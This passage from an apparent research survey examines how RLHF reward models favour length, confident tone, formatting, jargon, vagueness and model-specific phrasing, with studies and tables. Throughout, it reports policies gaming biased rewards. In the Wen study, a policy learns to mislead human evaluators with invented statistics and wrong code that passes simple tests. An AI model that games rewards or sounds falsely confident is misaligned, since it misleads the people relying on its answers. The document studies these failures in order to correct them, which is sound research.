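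If the 60% majority for longer answers had been pure bias, the same filter would have removed it exactly. In real data, longer answers deserve only part of their majority, and balancing overcorrects by roughly that part. Padded maths solutions would show this most clearly, because their extra words add no content that could offset the learned penalty on length. Singhal and colleagues found slightly negative correlations after balancing WebGPT and Stack (−0.13 and −0.09), which is consistent with this explanation.

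### Correcting for length in evaluation

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the benchmark was easy to game. The baseline model's win rate against itself is 50% by definition. Telling it to be concise lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

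Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(θm − θb + φ·tanh(Δ/sd(Δ)) + (ψm − ψb)·γx)

Here θm and θb stand for the general quality of the model and the baseline, Δ is the difference in length between their answers, and sd(Δ) is its standard deviation. The last term accounts for the difficulty γx of each instruction. The tanh function flattens, so each additional word counts for less. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

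Suppose a model otherwise ties with the baseline, has φ = 0.8, and writes answers one standard deviation longer. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, which raises its win rate to 65%. The correction returns it to 50%.

With the correction, the concise and detailed versions of the baseline scored 41.9% and 51.6%, a much smaller gap than before. The rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the bootstrap p-value was 0.07. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which Dubois and colleagues read as consistent with those models having exploited the old metric.

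The regression uses only answer length, so it also removes reward for useful content that tends to come with length. It also fits one average adjustment for all instructions, whereas best-of-n compares answers to a single prompt. This difference mattered when Fein and colleagues applied an existing calibration method, which also works across prompts, to their five reward models. The average correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 over all prompts together, but rose slightly among answers to the same prompt, from 0.10 to 0.12.

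### Fitting the shape of the bias

A simple length penalty subtracts the same amount for every token, which assumes that the bias grows linearly with length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, instead train a small network to learn how reward depends on length. They first train an ordinary reward model without correcting its bias. The small network then learns to predict that model's reward from only the token count of each answer. In the last stage, training alternates between the two models, eight steps at a time. The reward model trains on preference labels with an extra loss that penalizes correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions, and the small network then learns whatever length dependence remains.

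On Anthropic's conversation data, the fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. A constant per-token penalty that suited short answers would therefore penalize long ones too heavily, because their extra tokens no longer raise the reward.

The ordinary reward model, built on Qwen2.5-7B, was right on 81% of test pairs where the preferred answer was longer, but on only 57% where it was shorter. Bias fitting changed these accuracies to 74% and 66%, and overall accuracy hardly changed (70.1% to 69.8%). In best-of-8 sampling, the corrected model raised the length-controlled win rate over the starting policy from 68.3% to 72.6% and cut the average answer from 148 to 125 tokens. A linear penalty reached a win rate of 69.2%. The gains were similar with a Gemma model as the base.

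Zhao and colleagues evaluated their method mainly with length-controlled AlpacaEval, so the method and the evaluation are based on the same assumption that length itself should not raise a response's score. They acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong, since users sometimes ask for longer answers.

### What a length penalty does to the rest of the answer

A length penalty can shorten answers but have side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO against the Skywork reward model built on Llama, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The penalties shortened the answers, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer open trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. With no penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting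 levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

The covariance rule of Shapira and colleagues suggests how this could happen. Under weak optimization, penalizing length shifts every other feature in proportion to its covariance with length. If the starting policy's longer answers hedge more, penalizing length also makes answers more confident.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed test set can't show whether a bias has been removed, has moved to another feature, or has been overcorrected, even if the true reward is known. The difference shows up only in what the optimized policy writes. They surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found no reports of the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart.

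### When longer answers still score higher

Reward models trained on raw preference data still generally favour long answers. Zhao and colleagues' uncorrected models do so even though they started from much newer language models than the ones Singhal and colleagues used. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites work that found a strong bias towards longer steps in reward models that grade reasoning step by step.

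Whether reward models trained on curated data favour longer answers depends on which answers are compared. On RewardBench 2, a standard test set, all five models that Fein and colleagues examined gave longer answers higher scores, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.61. Those correlations mix answers to different prompts, but only differences between answers to the same prompt affect what a policy learns. Correlations among 64 answers sampled for each prompt are therefore more useful. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, the correlation was 0.17 for DeBERTa, between 0.07 and 0.13 for the three Skywork models, and −0.06 for the AllenAI model. On maths questions, it was 0.30 for DeBERTa and within 0.03 of zero for the rest. The newer models are therefore close to neutral over the range of lengths that a policy produces on its own, and they score answers lower when padding nearly triples their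 length.

Research proposals differ greatly from both cases. They are open-ended, longer than most chatbot answers, and judged by different criteria, so neither the sign nor the size of the effect carries over. A developer would have to measure the effect on proposals by scoring many for the same prompt, and by padding some without changing the idea and scoring them again.

Part of the difficulty is that most prompts leave the right length open. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could be answered in a few sentences or several pages. It proposes stating a maximum length in the prompt, so that an answer over the limit loses automatically and a judge compares only answers that comply. Many strong models of the time ignored such limits, and one version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded them almost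 half the time. A page limit would suit proposals, since funders already impose one. It would keep proposals from growing past the limit, but a policy trained on a reward that favours length will still tend to use all the space allowed.

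## Confident tone

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty that made a policy sound more certain while its trivia answers got worse. A policy can also come to sound more certain without a length penalty, because annotators tend to reject text that expresses doubt and reward models learn to score it lower. Hedges such as "I think" or "I'm not sure, but" help readers decide which answers to check. A policy that stops hedging still makes the same errors, but readers no longer get that warning.

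### How the preference enters the labels

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for this bias in the four preference datasets behind OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model, the older model in the length experiments. They flagged texts containing a hedge or a strengthener (a phrase that asserts confidence, like "I'm certain"). Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% versus 2.72%.

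In pairwise comparisons, annotators chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with a strengthener. They also chose plain text 9% more often than text with a strengthener. Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against expressions of uncertainty but don't favor expressions of certainty. The results could also mean that annotators prefer text that expresses neither certainty nor doubt.

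The two readings have the same implication for a policy, because people take a plain statement as a confident one. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw trivia questions with the opening words of an AI's reply, and decided whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on replies with strengtheners nearly 90% of the time, and on plain replies just as often. When the reply opened with a hedge, they looked the answer up about 90% of the time. So a policy can sound confident by dropping its hedges, without adding strengtheners.

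The annotators had some reason to mark hedges down if they couldn't check the answers. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine chat models to express their certainty on multiple-choice exam questions, 53% of the answers with strengtheners were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. But hedges accompany errors because they mark the answers most likely to be wrong, and penalizing them doesn't correct those answers.

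The reward model's preference was much stronger than the one in its training data. Zhou and colleagues gave the DeBERTa model questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with replies built from 30 common phrases. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with strengtheners 0.82 and hedged replies −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies means that the plain reply should win 99.7% of the time, whereas the majorities in the labels were slim. These very short replies are unlike most of the training texts, so the exact gap deserves little weight. Still, Singhal and colleagues found a similar pattern for length, where a weak regularity in the labels became a strong one in the scores.

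### Stated confidence and the reward model

A policy can also state its confidence as a number. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models respond to such numbers in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of every answer in RewardBench, a standard test set of nearly 3,000 answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The number was random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. A prompt explained the scale to the reward model.

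The table gives results for three models. The first, ArmoRM, is a published reward model built on Llama 3. Leng and colleagues later used the second for PPO. The third is a policy trained with DPO, which can serve as a reward model by scoring a text by how much training changed the probability the policy assigns to it. The percentages exclude ties.

| | Better answer beats worse, no confidence stated | Better answer: high confidence beats low | Worse answer: high confidence beats low | Worse answer with high confidence beats better answer with low |
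|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 92% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Llama 3 reward model | 83% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Tulu 2 (DPO) | 75% | 60% | 59% | 36% |

The results in the second column are reasonable, since a good answer deserves high confidence. The fault appears in the third column, where two copies of the same bad answer differ only in a random confidence score and the copy with the higher score usually wins. In the last column, that score made ArmoRM get most pairs wrong, although it had ranked 92% of the plain pairs correctly. The DPO model was much less sensitive to the score. A bare confidence line is rare in ordinary preference data, so these models were reacting to something their training had hardly covered.

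### Hedging a correct answer

Fein and colleagues tested verbal hedges on the same five reward models as in their length experiment. They worded each answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". The questions came from four sets with known answers, covering grade-school maths, academic subjects, trivia with plausible wrong options, and a mixture of reasoning tasks. As before, an ideal reward model would score unhedged correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and unhedged wrong answers.

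All five models tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, although the hedged ones should rank higher. On maths, the four newer models scored the hedged wrong answer higher on only 0.7% to 5.6% of questions. The one exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was the AllenAI model on trivia, which favoured the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time.

Hedging also made the reward models worse at picking a correct answer over a wrong one. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa, 22.6 for the AllenAI model, 23.1 for the Skywork model built on Qwen 8B, 27.1 for the one built on Llama 8B, and 30.6 for the one built on Qwen 0.6B. On maths, the Skywork model built on Llama scored the hedged correct answer above the unhedged wrong one on just 26.5%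 of questions.

Penalizing hedges would be easier to defend if reward models did it only when they could identify the correct answer. To check whether they do, Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the reward model had ranked the plain answers correctly. On maths the split made no difference, with the four newer models scoring the plain correct answer above its hedged version at least 99% of the time in both groups. The AllenAI model on trivia again came closest to the ideal, scoring the plain correct answer higher on 84.6% of the questions where it had ranked the plain answers correctly and 23.5% of those where it hadn't.

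The results depend heavily on how the doubt is expressed. DeBERTa had the mildest penalty here, although it gave hedged replies about capitals such low scores. Fein and colleagues also added labels of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers, and measured how well each reward model's highest-scoring label correlated with whether the model had got the question right. The Skywork model built on Llama did best, with a correlation of 0.35, yet it had one of the largest penalties for a hedge in prose. Testing a reward model with confidence labels could therefore give a misleading picture of how it treats proposals, which usually express doubt in ordinary sentences.

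### What the policy learns

Suppose a policy has a probability p of being right about something. Hedging costs it h points of reward if the answer turns out right and gains it w points if the answer turns out wrong. The expected gain from hedging is

(1 − p)·w − p·h

which is positive when p is below w/(w + h). If h and w are equal, hedging pays whenever the answer is more likely wrong than right, and the policy would learn to hedge in roughly the right places. Fein and colleagues' ideal order makes both numbers positive. In their measurements w was usually negative, because the hedge lowered the score of wrong answers too. Hedging then loses reward at every value of p, and a policy has nothing to gain from knowing when it is unsure.

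Optimization can remove most hedges. If a starting policy hedges 30% of its answers, the reward model scores the hedged version of an answer 1 point lower, and the KL penalty has strength 0.5, the optimal policy hedges about 5%. If the reward model lowers the score equally for right and wrong answers, the policy drops hedges from both at the same rate.

Zhou and colleagues found that the base version of GPT-3 and a version trained only on example answers used hedges more often than strengtheners, while the version trained with RLHF used strengtheners more often. Llama 2's chat models differed from their base models in the same way. When not instructed to express certainty, the nine chat models included a phrase about confidence in only 5% of their answers. However, developers change more than the reward between such versions, so these comparisons can't isolate the reward's effect.

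Leng and colleagues asked models to answer commonsense questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread across the scale before RLHF and bunched near the top afterwards, both for a Llama 3 model trained with PPO and for a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO.

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but in their own training runs with Llama 3, expected calibration error fell in nine of 12 tests (six question sets, each with and without step-by-step reasoning). This measure groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3. On maths with step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3's error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. A model that always states total certainty has an error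 of one minus its accuracy, which would be 0.45 before PPO and 0.26 after. So Llama 3 was probably stating near-total certainty both before and after PPO, and its error fell because it was right more often.

When the training prompts also asked the policy to state its confidence, the biased reward model scored that statement too, and the error rose in nine of the 12 tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it rose from 0.46 before training to 0.55, compared with 0.43 after ordinary PPO. This is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the comparison with ordinary PPO, because the overconfidence got worse when the reward model could reward it directly.

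### Whether people are convinced

A reward model's bias toward confident text would matter less if that text didn't mislead human readers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, recruited people to judge a policy's output before and after PPO. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy answered a two-option question about a long story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had the story and three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, a code model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could run tests.

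The rewards for the story questions came from two models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on Arena votes. The programming reward was based on whether the program passed the two easiest tests. Evaluators judged 250 questions per task without knowing which policy had written the output.

| | Story questions, reward from judged arguments | Story questions, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
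|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct after training, so almost all of the added approval was unearned. In the first column, evaluators did worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since those judging programs spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained policy's output, compared with 540 on the original's.

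Tone explains only part of this. The starting policy's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. The trained policy's arguments were consistent and sometimes included invented statistics, which one evaluator wrote had settled the matter. Invented evidence is a fault of substance, although it makes an argument sound authoritative to a hurried reader. The programming result has little to do with tone, since the trained policy's wrong programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests evaluators wrote.

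Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the code produced much of the effect reported in the original paper. The reward models were not given the story, so they could only judge whether an argument sounded plausible. The policy received a version cut to 482 tokens, while the stories average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the cut versions lacked the information needed to answer. In their own run of the original code, the trained policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

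Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the Arena-based reward model. They gave both the reward model and the policy enough of the story, switched to Llama 3.1 and prompted the policy to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they restored the original faults in the new set-up, by hiding the story from the reward model and cutting it short for the policy, the policy learned little, but accuracy still didn't fall as reward rose, so the change of model or the reasoning prompt also removed some of the original effect. They did not rerun the human study, the other story experiment or the programming experiment. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment measured it under ordinary conditions.

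Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They note that popular training software commonly truncates text, and say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate supervisors with no time to check long references. The critics are right that the original paper mentions neither the truncation nor the withheld story. Citing the experiment as typical of RLHF on questions with checkable answers overstates what it shows.

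Research proposals, however, are normally written and scored under something close to the disputed condition, in which the reward model had no access to the story and the policy had only a tenth of it. Neither the scorer nor the policy has access to the outcome of the proposed study. In the rerun, accuracy rose once both models had enough information to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but there is no equivalent fix for a study that hasn't happened yet. The original experiment may therefore be a better guide to proposals than to the question answering it was meant to represent.

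### Rewards that score calibration

When the answer can be checked, developers can reward honesty about confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The policy gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, the reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

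where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a long-established measure of how good a probability forecast was. A right answer given with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one costs 1. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

If the policy's true chance of being right is p, its expected reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The first term grows with accuracy, and the second is zero only when the policy reports its true chance of being right, so the policy gains from being both more accurate and honest about its confidence. When that chance is p = 0.6, reporting 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards give a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the policy loses nothing by sounding sure of both.

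A logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalties have no limit. If the reward is 1 point for a right answer plus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, an honest policy has a negative expected reward whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. It can do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. In a toy prediction task, Damani and colleagues found that a policy trained with the logarithmic score answered nearly every question with an invalid option and zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but 0% accuracy. With the Brier score, accuracy was 34.4% and the calibration error was 0.02.

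The MIT EECS article *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* reports that the method cut calibration error by up to 90% in a model with 7 billion parameters, without loss of accuracy. The tests included six datasets that the model hadn't trained on. Standard reinforcement learning had made the model's calibration worse than the base model's. Choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence from several also improved accuracy, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a policy trained to sound certain.

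None of this works without c. One substitute is to let the reward model decide what counts as right, as Leng and colleagues do in one of their two corrections to PPO. They strip the stated confidence from the response, score what remains as r̂, and compute

reward = r̂ + 2·(r̂ − average)·(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence and the average is taken over recent scores. A response that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 for claiming 90% confidence, and one that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8. On maths with step-by-step reasoning, this lowered Llama 3's calibration error from 0.26 to 0.15 and slightly raised its accuracy. The other correction retrains the reward model to score high confidence above low on preferred answers, and low above high on rejected ones.

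Developers could apply both corrections to proposals today, since neither needs known correct answers. But the corrections would teach the policy to be confident when the reward model scores a proposal highly. If the reward model rewards polish, the policy would learn to sound most confident in its most polished proposals.

A proposal could instead attach probabilities to its predicted results, which the Brier score could grade once someone had run the study. But that feedback takes weeks or years to arrive, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of scores. Developers could also train calibration on questions with known answers and hope that it carries over to proposals. The six new datasets give some support for that, but their questions also had known answers, and forecasting an experiment may need a kind of judgment that such questions don't require.

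## Formatting, jargon, citations and familiar phrasing

Readers often take tidy headings, technical vocabulary and a full reference list as signs of careful work. A policy can easily produce all three, and they are common in research proposals. The evidence that reward models favour formatting and jargon is strong, but the evidence on citations is more mixed.

### What raters and reward models like in a layout

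*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) extended the study of bias from length to six other patterns: bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure, here are". It compared how often each pattern appeared in the winning and losing answers of four preference datasets. Arena voters tended to prefer longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings, but the margins were modest. For example, 18.5% of winning answers contained an exclamation mark, against 15.8% of losing ones. GPT-4 usually favoured the same patterns more strongly, and it also favoured emojis and links, which the human voters did not.

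Better answers may also be better formatted, so Zhang and colleagues then isolated the effect of each pattern. They generated answers with seven open models, selected those that contained a pattern, and deleted the pattern. This gave 200 pairs per pattern in which the two answers differed only in formatting. The table shows how often several models preferred the formatted version, with a tie counting as half a win. A model that ignored formatting would score about 50%.

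| | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 87% | 89% |
| Skywork critic (compares two answers) | 99% | 89% | 97% | 78% | 75% | 85% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 65% | 60% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 31% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 27% | 29% |

The last three are reward models that score one answer at a time. All five models favoured bold text, but they disagreed about everything else. ArmoRM, which rates qualities such as helpfulness and correctness separately before combining them, was neutral on lists and marked links down. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases, favoured bold text less than FsfairX did but favoured lists more. The 76% figure for GPT-4 on lists is uncertain, because the paper's detailed counts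 (44.5% wins and 53% ties) imply 71%.

These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how large it is. GPT-4 can call a tie, and often did. A reward model gives continuous scores and almost never ties, so one that scores every bolded answer just 0.01 higher would reach 100%. The size of the gap affects what a policy learns, and a win rate doesn't measure it.

For GPT-4, the preference was sometimes large enough to override a difference in content. In one of two examples from Zhang and colleagues, the question was how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 preferred a more rigorous solution to a looser one, but switched when the looser one had bold text. Both solutions reached the same correct answer, so the switch mattered little here.

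### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data is enough to create such a preference. They removed every example containing the pattern from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 had labeled. They then mixed in a small number of pairs that were identical except for the pattern, always labeling the formatted answer as better. They trained a reward model built on Llama 3 8B on each mixture and measured its preference as before.

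| Share of biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The added pairs make up 0.70% of the data and number only a few hundred. They have a large effect because the two answers in each pair differ only in formatting, so the reward model can reduce its loss on them only by scoring formatting higher. The rest of the data contained no formatted answers, so nothing in it offset this effect. In ordinary preference data, formatted answers sometimes lose, so a few hundred biased pairs would probably have a weaker effect. The reward model also slightly favoured bold text when its training data contained none, so deleting formatted examples doesn't guarantee a neutral reward model.

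### What policies do with a format bias

Best-of-n sampling gradually increased formatting. Zhang and colleagues sampled n answers from the chat version of Llama 3 8B and kept the one that scored highest on a reward model with both planted biases. As n grew, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Formatting also increased when they used the reward model without planted biases.

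Training had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues started from a version of Llama 3 8B that had learned only from example answers and almost never used bold text. They compared PPO with two forms of DPO. Offline DPO labels one batch of the starting policy's answers and trains on it once. Iterative DPO repeats this process with new answers from the updated policy each round, and the study used three rounds. All three methods used the reward model with both planted biases, and the two forms of DPO used the same total number of prompts.

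| | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Over three rounds, iterative DPO raised the share of answers with bold text from one in 270 to more than one in four, multiplying the odds by about 99. Reweighting the starting policy's own texts barely changes the frequency of something it almost never writes, so offline DPO left bold text rare even though it multiplied the odds by about 12. Iterative DPO had a larger effect because it replaces the reference policy after each round, so in later rounds the KL penalty measures movement from a policy that already uses more bold text. A developer who keeps resetting the reference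 this way gets less protection from the penalty than its strength suggests.

The win rate tripled under iterative DPO, while the maths score rose by less than four points. Some of that win rate probably reflects better answers, since the reward model was also trained on tens of thousands of ordinary comparisons. But AlpacaEval's judge is a version of GPT-4, which prefers bold text and lists, and AlpacaEval corrects only for length. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from better answers and how much from formatting.

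A reward model can have this effect without a planted bias. Zhang and colleagues also report on a policy that another group trained from the same starting point with iterative DPO and an ordinary reward model. It used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy in the table.

### Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

Human voters can reward style in the same way. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it announced an Arena score of 1417 for what it called an experimental chat version of the Maverick model, which was not the version it released for download. LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons. It said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also said that, in its early analysis, style and tone had been an important factor. The downloadable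 version ranked far lower when LMArena added it to the leaderboard.

Meta did not explain in its announcement how it had trained the experimental version, so we can't tell from this case whether a learned reward model was responsible. But the case shows that a developer can greatly improve a model's standing on a leaderboard of human votes by tuning the model to those votes. Developers also use Arena votes to train reward models, which can then pass the voters' preferences on to other policies.

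### Jargon and vagueness

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how reward models respond to jargon and vagueness, which are more common in research proposals than emojis. They made counterfactual edits that increased one feature at a time, and used the double rewriting described earlier to cancel unintended changes. The jargon edit turned "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". The vagueness edit replaced an explanation that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes with general benefits such as "supports health, and enhances well-being".

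The jargon questions came from Arena. The vagueness questions were closer to research, because 78 of the 100 were natural language processing questions that people wrote for a dataset on research writing. Four reward models, all trained on an earlier collection of Skywork preference data, scored the pairs.

Averaged over the five features in the study, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than 50%, which is worse than choosing at random. The LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also disagreed with people, most of all on vagueness and length.

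In the jargon study, annotators could call a tie, but the disagreement measure records only whether the majority favoured the edited answer. A pair therefore counts as a disagreement if people saw no difference and the reward model slightly preferred the jargon. The annotators were also members of the public in the United States and Britain, and specialists might tolerate, or want, more technical language.

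The preference for jargon may have come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one had a list or similar structure, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Yet when people judged pairs that differed mainly in jargon, they liked jargon less than those labels implied. Technical terms in ordinary answers tend to come with expertise, which is a good reason to choose an answer, but a reward model that learns only from the labels can reward the terms instead. On the edited pairs, the five features' average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's.

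Vagueness may also earn credit because vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so annotators penalize them less, as Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest. An annotator can think of several reasons why changing how a model splits rare words might not halve its error rate on them, but has nothing specific to object to in the claim that a method "improves robustness, efficiency and interpretability".

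This is a serious problem for proposals, because testable claims are part of their substance. If a reward model scores broad coverage above specific prediction, a policy can raise its score by replacing one risky claim with four safe ones. The resulting proposal will be harder to criticize and less useful to the people running the study. Jargon is harder to classify as style or substance. "Fine-tune with a rank-16 adapter" is jargon, but it specifies what the experimenter should do. Only terms that add no information are pure style, so an edit that strips out all technical language would remove some substance too.

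The paper's main experiments measure preferences but do not train policies against these reward models. How far a policy would drift towards jargon or vagueness also depends on how much its outputs vary in each, which the experiments did not measure. Retraining the reward models on counterfactual pairs substantially reduced both biases.

### Phrasing that resembles a particular model

Some stylistic preferences have no simple name. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour text that reads as though a particular language model wrote it. They used ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each text y written in response to a prompt x, they calculated the average log-probability that model m gives each byte of the text, s_m. A high value alone could just mean that the text is ordinary, so they subtracted the median for the other nine models:

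Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other models p

If a Qwen model gives a text an average log-probability of −0.20 per byte and the median for the other models is −0.25, then Δs is +0.05 and the text is unusually Qwen-like. Fein and colleagues computed Δs for 4,800 texts by 24 language models and correlated it with the scores of the five reward models from their length and hedging experiments. The table gives four of the ten comparisons for each reward model.

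| Reward model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | +0.27 | +0.11 | +0.01 | −0.12 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.25 | +0.19 | −0.21 | +0.05 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.24 | +0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.37 | +0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| DeBERTa | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.16 | −0.23 |

All five reward models gave higher scores to text that resembled the output of Qwen 2.5 7B. The three Skywork models scored text like Llama 2's lower, while DeBERTa scored it higher. The correlations between resemblance and reward were weak, averaging 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value across the ten language models. Squaring them gives a rough estimate of the share of variation in reward ranks associated with resemblance to one model, about 1% on average and up to about 14% for the strongest pairing.

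Fein and colleagues warn that a reward model might inflate the scores of a policy built on the same language model. Their results support this only in part. Both reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B gave higher scores to text resembling that model's output, but they raised scores more for text resembling Qwen 2.5 7B's. The one built on Qwen 3 0.6B gave slightly lower scores to text resembling its own base model's output.

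These are correlations, not results of counterfactual edits, so text that resembles Qwen 2.5 7B's might simply be better. Like the length correlations on RewardBench 2, they also mix answers to different prompts. So to find out whether a policy would drift towards Qwen's phrasing, a developer would have to measure the correlations among many answers to the same prompt, for each prompt.

Removing this sensitivity is harder than removing a length bias. For the simpler biases, Fein and colleagues found a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates, for example, long answers from short ones, and subtracted each activation's component along it. To see which biases suit this method, they trained a simple classifier on those activations to separate two groups of texts. They scored it from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect separation), then removed the direction it had used and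 trained another.

For length, classifiers on the AllenAI model's activations scored 0.996 before the removal and 0.509 after, so one direction carried nearly all the information. For style, they scored only 0.66 to 0.85 before the removal, depending on the reward model, and afterward about 0.53 for four of the five models and 0.62 for the other. Removing a direction therefore eliminated most of the style signal that a simple classifier could detect, but the classifier had detected only part of that signal. Fein and colleagues conclude that the rest depends on the prompt and is mixed up with content, so no single global correction can work. They base this on the classifier results and did not test a style correction on the rewards themselves.

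Readers would struggle to spot this bias in a policy that writes proposals, because a slight preference for one model family's word choice and sentence rhythm is not visible on the page the way bold text is. The reward could favour such phrasing across thousands of training updates without producing anything a reviewer would call a fault.

### Citations as a sign of authority

Citing a published study makes a claim look supported, and many readers don't take the time to check the source. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, studied how citations affect preferences between answers to scientific questions. Their main dataset, SciArena, has 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two answers based on the same retrieved documents. They fitted a regression that estimates the effect of each feature while controlling for the others and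 for which language models wrote the answers.

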